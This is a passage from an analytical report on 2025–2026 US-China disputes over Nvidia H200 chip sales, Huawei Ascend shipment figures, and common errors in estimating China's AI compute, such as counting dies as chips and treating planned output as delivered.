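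- **March.** Nvidia had US licences and was restarting production. Tom's Hardware cites a *Financial Times* report that the two governments then made conflicting demands. Beijing told companies to limit their Nvidia chips to operations abroad, but Washington required buyers to use them only in China, so shipments stalled at customs.
- **June.** The Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reported that by the time Trump agreed to the sales, Beijing had switched to promoting domestic chips.
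- **Second-quarter results.** Nvidia said it had begun shipping small batches, which brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews.

The forecast of a few million 910Cs was far too high. Epoch estimates 430,000, and Huawei shipped only 572,000 Ascends of all types in the first half of the year. Moolenaar's doubts about the 910C look justified, since Epoch expects Huawei to build this year's 910Cs with stockpiled foreign memory. But Huawei increased its shipments by switching to the 950.

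Too few H200s arrived during the year to take much business from Huawei or give China the boost that McGuire feared, so the larger arguments remain untested. But China's reluctance suggests that Beijing shared Sacks's view that H200s could weaken demand for domestic chips, and was willing to give up some compute to prevent it.

### Common errors in fleet estimates

The H200 dispute depended partly on errors that recur in estimates of China's compute. The most common is to count dies as chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a plan for 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies are enough for at most 800,000 910Cs before any packaging losses. The correct figure is therefore 0.63 million H100-equivalents, and treating each die as a 910C doubles it to 1.26 million. Moolenaar's letter makes a similar error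 in calling TSMC's nearly three million dies "chips".

Reports often repeat planned output as if it had been delivered. The plan for 600,000 910Cs is 40% higher than Epoch's later estimate of 430,000. Epoch's total has the same problem, because its figure of 750,000 950PRs is a reported shipping target. An analyst should label each number as planned, produced, shipped or installed, and add together only numbers with the same label.

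The officials' comparison of CloudMatrix with the NVL72 is between single systems, so it doesn't show how total compute compares. Matching the combined peak performance of Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 76,000 CloudMatrix systems at 300 PFLOPS each, containing 29 million 910Cs. Huawei's 430,000 910Cs would be enough for about 1,100 systems.
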